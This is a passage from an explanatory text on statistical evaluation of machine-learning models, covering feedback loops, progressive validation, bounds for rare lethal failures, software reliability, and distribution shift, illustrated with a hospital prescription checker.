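Data can change because of the model itself, as well as outside causes such as a dialysis centre. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For instance, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. In the paper's framework, deploying a model with parameters θ produces a data distribution D(θ), and the model's performative risk is its average loss on data from D(θ). Cross-validation uses data collected under an earlier model, or under none, so it estimates the new model's loss on the distribution of those data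 rather than on D(θ).

One of their examples, retold here as a traffic forecast, shows how far cross-validation error can be from error after deployment. The model forecasts congestion on a road as a number between 0 and 1. If the forecast is ½ or more, every driver avoids the road and it stays empty, an outcome of 0. If the forecast is lower, every driver takes the road and it jams, an outcome of 1. Retraining after an empty day produces a forecast of 0, so the road jams. Retraining on the jam produces a forecast of 1, so the road empties, and the cycle repeats forever. Cross-validation reports zero error in each round because all the outcomes within a round are identical. Yet every new forecast has the maximum squared error of 1, whereas a constant forecast of ½ would have a squared error of ¼.

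Perdomo and colleagues also prove conditions under which retraining converges. The loss must be smooth and strongly convex (curved like a bowl, with a single lowest point), and the data distribution must not shift too much in response to the model. Let ε measure how far the distribution moves for each unit of change in the parameters, β the smoothness of the loss, and γ its minimum curvature. If εβ/γ is less than 1, each full retraining multiplies the distance to a stable model by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is one half, ten retrainings reduce the distance about a thousandfold. Without strong convexity, which neural networks generally lack, retraining can fail to converge even if the distribution shifts only slightly in response to the model.

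In a simulation based on 18,357 credit records, applicants could adjust three of their ten features to look less likely to default. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly, but failed to converge when they responded strongly.

A stable model is one that retraining would leave unchanged, because it is already the best fit to the data it produces. It is not necessarily the most accurate model, and the most accurate one may do more harm. In an example that fits a formula from Perdomo and colleagues, 70% of a group of borrowers would default if the bank forecast 50%, and each additional percentage point in the forecast would raise the default rate by 0.1 percentage points.

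| Forecast | Actual default rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, the rate in the original data | 72% | 0.2020 |
| 72.2%, the stable forecast | 72.2% | 0.2006 |
| 75%, the forecast with the lowest error | 72.5% | 0.2000 |

The most accurate forecast overstates the risk and causes the most defaults. It is the most accurate because outcomes are easier to predict as they become more one-sided. The difference is small here, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, show that stable models can be far from the lowest performative risk and develop methods for minimising that risk directly. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) notes that minimising performative risk improves accuracy but that its broader effects remain poorly understood. A falling error rate is therefore weak evidence of safety when the model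 can influence the outcomes.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) removes the restrictions on how the data respond. It proves that any online algorithm with sublinear regret converges to stability. Regret is the algorithm's total loss minus that of the best fixed model in hindsight, and "sublinear" means that the average gap per round shrinks towards zero. In the traffic example, no single forecast is stable, so the result can only apply to a mix of versions. An algorithm that moved its forecast in ever smaller steps would eventually hover around ½, with the road jammed about half the time and a squared error near ¼. The mix would be stable, but further training would not remove this large error.

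In a hospital, feedback can corrupt the labels. Suppose that after release the pharmacists check only the prescriptions that the model flags, and the records list all the others as safe. A lethal dose the model missed is then recorded as safe. Training on these records pushes the next version towards the same miss, and any test on them counts the miss as correct. The pharmacists could break this loop by checking a random sample of unflagged prescriptions, though a small sample would rarely include a lethal one. Diethe and colleagues warn of less visible loops, in which one model's outputs become inputs to other systems that may contain models of their own.

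### Testing each version on the next data

Progressive validation evaluates a model that keeps changing by testing each version on the next data to arrive before the model learns from them. For the hospitals, this means scoring Monday's version on that week's prescriptions before adding them to the training data. Blum, Kalai and Langford introduced the method in 1999 as an alternative to a single held-out set. In the traffic example, it would give a squared error of 1 in every round, where cross-validation gives zero.

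The theory behind it is simple when the data are i.i.d. Let zₜ be the record that arrives at step t and hₜ₋₁ the version in use at that point. The loss ℓ(hₜ₋₁, zₜ) lies between 0 and 1, and err(hₜ₋₁) is that version's prediction error. Since zₜ had no part in training hₜ₋₁, the loss on it equals err(hₜ₋₁) on average, whatever happened earlier. Chance gaps between the two therefore tend to cancel out over many records. Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile used this in 2004 to prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

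(1/n) Σ err(hₜ₋₁) ≤ (1/n) Σ ℓ(hₜ₋₁, zₜ) + √(2 ln(1/δ)/n).

Theorists call such results online-to-batch bounds because they turn the running score of a model that learns one record at a time into a guarantee about new data from the same source. If pharmacists labelled every one of the 10.4 million prescriptions in a year, the last term would be about 0.08 percentage points at 95% confidence. That margin is small enough for measuring ordinary mistakes, but it is hundreds of times larger than a failure rate of one in a million.

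The bound holds for any update rule, including the antibiotic model that moves its prediction halfway towards each new course, so it does not require the stability that the confidence intervals for cross-validation needed. However, it covers only the average error of versions that have already been in use, which excludes the version that the hospitals will release next Monday. If that version's update causes catastrophic forgetting, next week's patients are at risk even though the bound still holds.

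On i.i.d. data, the developer can avoid this gap by using past versions of the model instead of insisting on the newest. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues give a way to choose a past version whose error is close to the average. With a convex loss, such as squared error, the developer can also average the predictions of all past versions, and the error of the averaged prediction is at most the average error of those versions. Both options follow new data more slowly than a continually learning model would.

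Under drift, even the past versions need a further correction. Let errₜ be the error on the source at step t. Progressive validation now estimates the average of errₜ(hₜ₋₁), in which each version faces the source of its own time. The hospitals need to know about the next step, T + 1. For the same past versions, the average error there is

(1/T) Σ errₜ(hₜ₋₁) + (1/T) Σ [err_T₊₁(hₜ₋₁) − errₜ(hₜ₋₁)].

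Kuznetsov and Mohri, who study forecasting from non-stationary data, bound the added term with what they call the discrepancy, the largest such gap between past and future error among the models under consideration. In the kidney example, suppose the model is locked and the share of kidney patients stays at 1% for 52 weeks, then jumps to 30%. Progressive validation gives an error of about 2.38% for the year, and the added term is 11 percentage points. More data from those 52 weeks would reduce the sampling error but not the 11 points.

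Giving recent weeks more weight helps if the drift is gradual. Suppose instead that the share rises by half a percentage point every week, which raises the locked model's error by 0.19 points a week. An average over the last 52 weeks would understate next week's error by about 5 points, and an average over the last four by about 0.5. The sampling term would grow from 0.08 to 0.27 points because four weeks contain fewer prescriptions. The shorter window is clearly better here, but only because the hospitals expect the trend to continue next week.

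### Why past data cannot bound the next change

Kuznetsov and Mohri can estimate part of the discrepancy by comparing older data with the most recent data. The rest is the gap between the most recent data and the next data to arrive, which they have to assume is small.

No statistic calculated from past records can bound future error without an assumption about how the data will change. Suppose two hospital groups have identical models and identical records up to Sunday night. On Monday, one opens a dialysis centre and its model's error rises to 13.4%, while the other group doesn't and its error stays at 2.38%. Any calculation on the records gives both groups the same bound, which must be at least 13.4% to be valid for both. The records also can't rule out a third group that receives only prescriptions its model gets wrong, so a bound that held for every possible future would have to be 100%.

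The assumption can come from knowledge about the hospitals instead of the prescription data. If the number of dialysis beds limits kidney patients to 30% of prescriptions, and the error rates within each group stay the same, the locked model's error cannot exceed 13.4%. If that share can rise by at most two percentage points a week, the model's error can rise by at most 0.76 points a week. A manager can check such limits against admission plans. Alarms on live data can also detect a broken limit, but only after the new prescriptions start to arrive.

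For a model that updates every week, the hospitals must also limit how much an update can raise the error within each group. They can test this before release on fresh labelled prescriptions from both groups. Diethe and colleagues propose rerunning tests as the data evolve, which they call progression testing. But the limits and tests only cover groups that someone has thought to name. For example, capping the error for kidney patients does not limit the error for newborns.

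## How many tests a rare failure requires

Lethal misses are too rare to appear in an ordinary test, even if the patients stay the same and nobody updates the prescription checker. The developer then has to work out what to conclude about the rate of lethal misses from a test that found none.

### The rule of three

Suppose the checker lets a lethal dose through with probability p at each use, and the developer tests it on n independent prescriptions from the same source. The chance that the test is clean, with no lethal miss at all, is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer can rule out values of p that would make a clean test very unlikely, and the usual threshold is 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

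p ≈ 3/n.

If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the test would have shown at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper confidence bound, and they call this shortcut the rule of three. They use it when a test finds no failures, because the usual formula then gives an interval from zero to zero.

For 10,000 clean tests, the bound is about 3 in 10,000. A checker that missed a lethal dose once in 100,000 uses would still get through all 10,000 tests without a miss about 90% of the time, because (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 is about 0.905. In ten million uses, it would let through about 100 lethal doses. Showing that the rate is at most one in a million takes 3 million clean tests, which is as many prescriptions as the hospitals write in 15 weeks.

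A checker that only just meets the target, with a true rate of exactly one lethal miss in a million prescriptions, will probably fail this test. It has a 5% chance of checking 3 million prescriptions without a lethal miss. To pass nine times out of ten, it would need a true rate of about one in 28 million. The developer can plan to allow one lethal miss, but the test must then include about 4.7 million prescriptions to support the same claim.

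The rule assumes that the tests are independent. If daily renewals mean that the 10,000 records contain only 1,000 separate decisions, the bound is closer to 3 in 1,000. The rule also assumes that someone recognises every failure. If the pharmacist who labels a prescription overlooks the same danger as the model, a lethal error is recorded as a correct answer.

The developer needs far fewer tests if it tests the checker only on lethal doses. Suppose one prescription in 1,000 contains a lethal dose. A rate of one lethal miss in a million prescriptions then means that the checker misses one lethal dose in 1,000, and 3,000 lethal doses tested without a miss are enough. However, the developer must know how common lethal doses are, and the 3,000 examples must resemble the ones that doctors prescribe. Invented overdoses of a hundred times the normal amount would be much easier to catch than a standard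 dose that is lethal to a patient with a rare enzyme deficiency.

### Why ten folds do not multiply the evidence

Ten-fold cross-validation on 10,000 prescriptions tests each prescription once, so it produces 10,000 results. Repeating it ten times with new random folds produces 100,000 results, but they still come from the same 10,000 prescriptions, so a bound of 3 in 100,000 would be wrong. Suppose one prescription in 200,000 gives the dangerous cancer drug to a patient with the enzyme deficiency. The dataset has about a 5% chance of containing such a prescription, however many times it is split.

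Even the bound of 3 in 10,000 is only approximate for cross-validation. Each of the ten models is tested on 1,000 prescriptions, which alone support a bound of 3 in 1,000. Pooling the results gives a bound of 3 in 10,000 on the average failure rate of the ten models. That bound would be valid if the developer had trained the ten models beforehand and tested each on fresh prescriptions. In cross-validation, however, the developer uses each prescription for both training and testing, so the results are not independent. They also do not cover the refitted model.

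The dependence can matter a great deal if the learning method is unreliable. For example, a method might produce a safe model from 90% of training sets, but a model that misses a lethal dose in 1% of uses from the other 10%. Its average failure rate would be 1 in 1,000. The ten models in cross-validation share most of their training data, so they might be either all safe or all dangerous. If so, cross-validation would find no failures 90% of the time, and each time the developer would claim an upper bound of 3 in 10,000, though the method's average failure rate is more than three times as high. If each of the 10,000 tests had used a model trained on its own fresh dataset, the chance of finding no failures would have been about 1 in 22,000.

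To apply the rule of three properly to the released model, the developer has to test that model on prescriptions it never trained on.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

The same arithmetic applies to aircraft software. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) discusses the requirement that critical systems in civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. At exactly that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

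They use Bayesian statistics, which starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what an observer believes about the failure rate before any tests. The test results then update it. If the observer starts by treating all failure rates as equally plausible and then sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of a further t hours without one is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. An observer must therefore watch the system run for a billion hours without failing, or about 114,000 years, to have an even chance that it will run for another billion.

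Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate how much testing many copies of a system at once would shorten the expected wait for a single failure. Their example system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission.

| Copies running in parallel | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
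| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure is too few for a reliable test, and waiting for three would take 342 years even with 10,000 copies.

Butler and Finelli's figures are so large partly because a flight-control program handles about ten inputs a second. A system that receives one input a month, and needs a tenth of a second to process it in a test, could be tested in only 16 days. The prescription checker is more like the second system. If each prescription takes a tenth of a second, one computer could run the checker on 3 million of them in three and a half days. But as Butler and Finelli point out, testers must also check each answer. At one minute per prescription, that would take pharmacists 50,000 hours, or more than 25 years of full-time work for one person.

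Butler and Finelli argue that combining several programs doesn't remove the need for this many tests, because the assumption that the programs fail independently is itself a claim about very rare events. Suppose two prescription checkers each miss a lethal dose once in 1,000 prescriptions. The developer could support each figure separately with 3,000 clean tests. If the failures are independent, both checkers miss the same lethal dose only once in a million prescriptions. But to confirm that joint rate, the developer would have to run about 3 million tests on the pair.

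Butler and Finelli also describe experimental evidence against independence. Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, and versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. According to Littlewood and Strigini, one reason is that some inputs are hard for every version. Suppose both prescription checkers miss errors only in the hardest 1% of prescriptions, where each misses 10%. Each still fails once in 1,000 prescriptions overall. But even if their misses within the hard group are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 prescriptions, a hundred times the one-in-a-million rate expected if their misses were independent across all prescriptions.

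In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) apply the calculation behind the rule of three to driverless cars. American driving caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet has no higher a death rate, the fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

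| Claim, at 95% confidence | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, if none occur in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The death rate to within 20%, if it is about 1.09 | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| A death rate below the human rate, if it is in fact 20% lower, with an 80% chance of detecting this | 11 billion | About 500 years |

The last two claims need so many more miles because the testers have to observe enough deaths to estimate a rate. About 99 people would die during the 11 billion miles. Claims about more common events need far fewer miles. For instance, 3.9 million miles without an injury would support a claim that the fleet's injury rate is no higher than human drivers' rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

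Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't establish safety before release, and recommend adding methods such as simulation and accelerated testing. They also expect the technology to change quickly. If so, the software at the end of a 12.5-year test would be quite different from the software at the start.

### Adding evidence from outside the tests

The rule of three uses only the test results, but a developer usually knows more. For example, someone may have analysed the program or added a fixed dose limit that overrides the model. Conservative Bayesian inference can use such knowledge without a full prior. The assessor makes one limited statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most one in a million". The method then considers every prior that agrees with the statement and takes the worst result any of them gives after the tests.

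Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, give the formula. Let y be the claimed limit on the failure rate, α the assessor's doubt about that limit, and n the number of clean tests. The expected failure rate is then at most

[y(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − α) + z(1 − z)ⁿα] / [(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − α) + (1 − z)ⁿα],

where z is the failure rate that makes the expression as large as possible. In this worst case, the failure rate is exactly y if the assessor is right and z if the assessor is wrong. With 10,000 clean tests and a doubt of 10%, z is about one in 10,000. A much higher rate would probably have shown up in the tests, and a much lower one would do less harm.

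For the prescription checker, with y equal to one in a million, the formula gives these worst-case expected rates:

| Doubt that the rate is at most one in a million | No tests | 10,000 clean tests | 3 million clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 29 in a million | 1.1 in a million |
| 10% | 10% | 4.9 in a million | 1.0 in a million |
| 1% | 1% | 1.4 in a million | 1.0 in a million |

An assessor who starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely would expect about 100 failures in a million after 10,000 clean tests. The assessor with 10% doubt expects at most 4.9 after the same tests, so the difference comes entirely from the prior. More testing can't push this second assessor's bound below one in a million, because the assessor never claimed that the rate might be lower. Littlewood and colleagues show that stating a probability of perfection, meaning a failure rate of exactly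 zero, would remove this floor. Such a probability is hard to justify for a model that already disagrees with pharmacists on 1% of prescriptions.

The approach is only as good as the reasons for the initial confidence. Littlewood and colleagues mention an assessor who is 90% confident in a failure rate because the developer followed a strict engineering standard, but they don't consider this a sound argument. The developer of the checker can't base 90% confidence on the 10,000 tests, because the formula would then count them twice. A fixed dose limit outside the model would be a better reason, provided it covers the patients for whom the model is likely to fail.

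Littlewood and Strigini give an example of how much a prior can contribute. Suppose an observer wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. Under one prior that leads to this conclusion, the chance was already 46% before testing, so the 1,000 hours add only four percentage points.

### What an update does to the evidence

Suppose the developer tests each of the year's 52 versions of the checker on 10,000 fresh prescriptions and finds no lethal miss in all 520,000 tests. If the source of the prescriptions stays the same, these results bound the average failure rate of the 52 versions at about 6 in a million. The bound for any particular version is still 3 in 10,000, and, as with progressive validation, the tests give no bound for next Monday's version.

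Even an update meant to repair a failure can make the system worse. Littlewood and Strigini point out that most software reliability models assume repairs work, although a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how bad it might be. The repaired program has to run for a long time without failing before anyone can be confident in it.

A record of good updates offers the hospitals only limited reassurance about the next one. In Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who starts with no opinion about a development method and sees it succeed n times out of n should give the next attempt a (n + 1)/(n + 2) probability of success. After 52 good updates, that probability is 53/54, which leaves a chance of nearly 2% that the next update is bad. The hospitals should therefore expect about one bad update in the following year. This calculation also requires them to know that the first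 52 updates were good. If a good update means at most one lethal miss in a million uses, they can know this only by testing each version to that standard.

Testing every version from scratch would take 52 × 3 million = 156 million clean tests a year. The hospitals handle only 10.4 million prescriptions a year, a fifteenth of that. Collecting 3 million prescriptions takes 15 weeks, so the developer would finish testing each version long after replacing it.

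The developer could label fewer prescriptions by reusing one secret test set every week. For 95% confidence in all 52 versions together, the set would need about 7 million prescriptions instead of the 3 million needed for one version, because each version is another chance to pass by luck. This works as long as every version passes, the patient population stays the same and nobody trains on the test set. If the developer uses a failure to repair a version, the next version has learned from the test, so passing it is weaker evidence of safety.

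Littlewood and colleagues offer a cheaper route by using evidence about the old system to assess its replacement. They assume that both systems do the same job in the same environment, and they let c be the assessor's confidence that the new one's failure rate is no higher than the old one's. If the old rate is known to be p, the expected rate of the new system before any tests is at most

1 − (1 − p)c.

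Suppose last week's checker has a known failure rate of one in a million, and the hospitals are 99% confident that this week's is no worse. The formula gives a worst-case expected failure rate of 1%, or 10,000 times the old rate, because it allows for a 1% chance that this week's checker fails every time. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that such results are extreme.

A modest number of tests on the new version greatly lowers the worst-case expected failure rate, to 1.4 in a million after 10,000 clean tests. The calculation is the same as before, with 1 − c as the doubt. Testing every version this way would take 520,000 tests a year instead of 156 million. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the assessor is 99% confident that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands and 90% confident that the new one is no worse. The worst-case expected rate falls from 11% without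 tests to 0.5% after ten clean tests and 0.104% after 1,000. It never falls below 0.1%, the limit claimed for the old system.

The result for the prescription checker depends almost entirely on the 99%, and catastrophic forgetting gives the hospitals a specific reason to doubt it. Small doubts also add up over many updates. If each of 52 updates has an independent 1% chance of making the checker worse, there is a 59% chance that none does. If the hospitals start from 59% confidence, 10,000 clean tests on the final version give a worst-case expected failure rate of about 22 in a million.

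Littlewood and colleagues prove that using an assessor's beliefs about an old system's failure rate as the prior for a new system can be too optimistic, even if the new system is certain to be no worse. For example, suppose the old system is equally likely to be perfect or to fail on 1% of uses. If the new system has the same prior, 1,000 clean tests almost rule out the 1% rate, and the expected failure rate falls to about 0.4 in a million. But if the update reduced any 1% failure rate to 0.1%, the expected rate after the same tests is about 270 in a million, because a system that fails on 0.1% of uses would pass all 1,000 tests about 37% of the time. The improvement makes the failure harder to detect, so the clean tests are weaker evidence that it is absent. The gap is smaller with a smoother prior. In one example from Littlewood and colleagues, the cautious figure after 100,000 clean tests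 is about three times the optimistic one.

### Kinds of input that nobody has seen

A developer can also estimate how much is missing from a dataset by counting the unusual records in it. Suppose the developer sorts the 10,000 prescriptions into kinds, each a combination of drug, dose range and age group, and finds that 40 kinds appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is that about 40/10,000 = 0.4% of the next prescriptions will be of kinds not in the dataset.

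This is a form of leave-one-out cross-validation. The analyst removes each prescription in turn and checks whether the other 9,999 include one of the same kind. The answer is no for exactly the 40 prescriptions whose kind appears once. If kind j has probability pⱼ, the expected proportion of such prescriptions is

Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)ⁿ⁻¹.

Each term is the probability that a new prescription is of kind j and that none of the n − 1 earlier ones are. The sum is therefore exactly the probability that a new prescription is of an unseen kind after n − 1 prescriptions. With 10,000 prescriptions, the difference between n − 1 and n is negligible.

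In the first week, 0.4% of 200,000 prescriptions is about 800. The 0.4% estimate depends on how finely the analyst divides prescriptions into kinds. If the analyst also separated them by the patient's exact weight and other drugs, almost every prescription would be the only one of its kind, and the estimate would be close to 100%. If the only kinds were "adult" and "child", it would be close to zero. The estimate is useful for safety only if the kinds reflect differences that could make the model fail.

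The estimate does not show how often the model fails on unseen kinds. The model might handle all of them correctly because they resemble kinds it was trained on. But a lethal miss in one of every 4,000 prescriptions of unseen kinds would produce the overall rate of one in a million. Leave-one-out cross-validation tests the model on unseen kinds, though only 40 times. Even if the model passes all 40 tests, its failure rate on unseen kinds could be as high as 7%. Since unseen kinds make up an estimated 0.4% of prescriptions, the overall rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000, the same bound as the rule of three gives for all 10,000 prescriptions.

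The Good-Turing estimate also assumes that the next prescriptions come from the same source as the old ones. It allows for a rare drug that adult wards use once a year, but not for a new ward. When the newborn ward opens, every prescription from it could be of a kind not seen before, but the estimate from the adult records would still be 0.4%.

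## Experiments with inputs unlike the training data

When the newborn ward opens, the hospitals have no figure for the prescription checker's accuracy there. Researchers in other fields have run many experiments in which they train models, measure their accuracy on held-out data, then test them on inputs from a different source. Among models that did well on held-out data, some were almost as accurate on the new inputs, some did no better than guessing, and others fell in between.

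### Equal scores, different models

Many different models can fit the same training data and reach nearly the same held-out score. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return any of them. The paper's simplest example is an epidemic forecast. In the standard model, each infected person at first infects β others a day and stays infectious for D days, so early infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. Early case counts reveal this rate, but not β and D separately.

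For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 1.2 with D = 1 both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day, which doubles the cases every three and a half days. A forecaster could not tell the two models apart by testing them on held-out early days. But the first predicts that 30% of the population will be infectious at the peak, and the second predicts 1.5%. The pair that the fitting program returns depends on its starting value.

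Neural networks have the same problem. They usually start from random weights, set by a number called the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier at the time, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger model that had already been trained on 300 million other images. They tested all the copies on digitally damaged versions of the held-out photographs and on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual settings.

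| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy | ResNet-50: standard deviation | BiT: mean accuracy | BiT: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out ImageNet photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points | 86.2% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points | 55.5% | 0.8 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points | 46.2% | 1.9 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points | 51.5% | 0.8 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points | 52.0% | 0.5 points |

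The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Held-out accuracy did not help identify the better copies, because its correlation with accuracy on damaged images was never clearly different from zero. Accuracy on ObjectNet varied little, but two ResNet-50 copies gave different answers on 51% of its images, compared with 25% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

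Similar differences appeared among ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. The versions differed only in their random initialization at the last stage of training, but their accuracy varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the ordinary test. Chance would rarely produce such a difference (p = 0.007), although only 287 images came from that camera. A test of a skin-disease model across skin types was less conclusive, because chance could explain most of the variation.

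D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times, producing 100 versions. When identifying which person a pronoun refers to, the versions ranged in accuracy only from 96.0% to 96.5%. But the correlation between a version's gender bias and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Some versions relied on stereotypes much more than others, and a version's accuracy hardly predicted how much it relied on them.

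These models are old, and BERT, with 340 million parameters, is small by current standards, so the exact spreads may not apply to newer models. But the effect persisted in BiT, a larger model trained on far more data.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a misleading pattern in the data. In one skin-cancer dataset, for example, doctors had drawn in ink around lesions they suspected, so every model with the best possible held-out score would share the defect of relying on the ink. An underspecified procedure could produce a sound model, but the held-out score does not show whether it has.

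Retraining the prescription checker may produce a different model each time. The hospitals could test one version on newborn prescriptions, find it safe, and a week later replace it with a version that has the same held-out score but approves overdoses. For this reason, D'Amour and colleagues treat a stress-test result as evidence about one trained model, not about the learning algorithm that produced it.

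### Failures hidden inside a good average

Sometimes the held-out data already contain the inputs a model fails on, but nobody has labelled them as a separate group. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes such a group in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. The study tested a network that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The network's AUC was 0.87 (guessing would give 0.5), meaning that it gave a random X-ray with the condition a higher score than a random one without it 87% of the time.

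A radiologist who reviewed the errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. The researchers then labelled the test images for drains and found that 80% of the test cases had one. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The network therefore did worse on patients who had not yet been treated, and an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

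The same study looked at a hip-fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994. The detector found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. The test included only 38 subtle fractures, so the lower figure reflects about four misses.

Developers can label likely subgroups in advance, but only if someone thinks of them. They can also ask a specialist to review the errors, as in the pneumothorax case, or use a program to group similar images and look for groups with many errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried such a program without giving it labels for drains. Drains appeared in 17% of cases in its high-error group and 84% in its low-error group. But on a collection of bone and joint X-rays, the program did not separate the subgroups already known to the researchers.

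*Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures in medical imaging do not always match the patient information that developers have. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that splitting results by recorded attributes cannot expose failures that depend on unrecorded properties of the image signal. Grouping images automatically may also miss the cause of the errors, because it usually relies on the network's internal representation of each image, and training tends to make the network discard variation that seems irrelevant to the task.

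Hidden groups also limit importance weighting, which corrected the checker's error rate only because the hospitals knew which patients had kidney failure.

### Tests on new places and later years

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets for studying realistic shifts, in which the test data come from new sources such as hospitals, cameras or users, or in which performance on some subgroups matters more than the average. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, studied shifts over time, using six tasks on five datasets. They chose each model's settings by cross-validation on earlier years, trained it on all those years, and tested it on later ones.

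| Task | Change in the test | Score on familiar data | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue images | New hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Toxic online comments | Worst demographic group instead of the average | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Code completion | New code repositories | 75.4% | 67.9% |
| Gender in American yearbook photographs | From before 1970 to later years | 98.0% | 79.5% |
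| Readmission to hospital | From 2008–2013 to later years | 73.0% | 61.3% |
| Death in hospital (AUC) | From 2008–2013 to later years | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Land use in satellite images | From 2002–2015 to 2016–2017 | 58.1% | 54.1% |

Koh and colleagues also describe a competition to predict where certain proteins bind to DNA. The leading models did much worse on new cell types than in cross-validation on the training cell types.

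A model may score lower on new inputs because they are harder, rather than because the shift harmed it. Where they had enough data, Koh and colleagues checked this by training a second model on a mixture of old and new sources and testing it on the same new inputs. A model that finds heads of wheat in photographs scored 49.6% on fields in unfamiliar regions, but 63.3% when its training data included some of those fields. This difference of nearly 14 points is a fairer estimate of the harm from the shift than a comparison of scores on two different test sets.

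The two benchmarks cannot show how often real shifts cause such losses, because their creators chose datasets with large losses. Koh and colleagues also list cases in which accuracy held up, such as object recognition by driverless cars in new locations. Special training methods did not reliably help in either benchmark. The best improvement in WILDS was on toxic comments, where extra emphasis on the worst-served group raised accuracy for that group from 56% to 70%, still well below the 92% average.

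Standard evaluation has been slow to take account of this. Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, describe held-out sets and cross-validation as the usual practice and object that neither accounts for how often shifts occur in use. They propose to estimate

accuracy in use = p × accuracy on shifted inputs + (1 − p) × accuracy on familiar inputs,

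where p is the share of shifted inputs. A detector of unusual inputs supplies p after a correction for its own mistakes. Suppose such a detector catches 90% of shifted prescriptions, wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones, and flags 12% of all prescriptions this week. The corrected share is (0.12 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 8.2%. If the checker's accuracy is 99% on familiar prescriptions and 80% on shifted ones, its overall accuracy is about 97.4%.

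On five image datasets, estimates of this kind were typically within 1 to 10 percentage points of the true accuracy. That is close enough to reveal a serious decline, but far too coarse to measure a failure rate of one in a million. The developer also needs labelled examples of the shift to obtain the 80%, and it has none for the newborn ward. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* reports that subtle changes in how a hospital takes its images can reduce accuracy without triggering shift detectors.

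### When held-out accuracy predicts accuracy elsewhere

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence in favour of held-out testing. It tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, on both familiar and shifted data. In many cases, plotting the two accuracies against each other put the models almost exactly on a line. Among 219 ImageNet models tested on a newly collected version of that dataset, accuracy on familiar data accounted for 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on shifted data. The figure was 98.4% for 162 satellite-image classifiers tested on later years and scored on the region where they did worst. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data changed both accuracies but rarely moved the model off the line.

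Accuracy on the shifted data was often much lower, but it was predictable. The lines are straight on the probit scale, which stretches out accuracies near 0% and 100%. It converts each accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 95% becomes 1.64 and 99% becomes 2.33.

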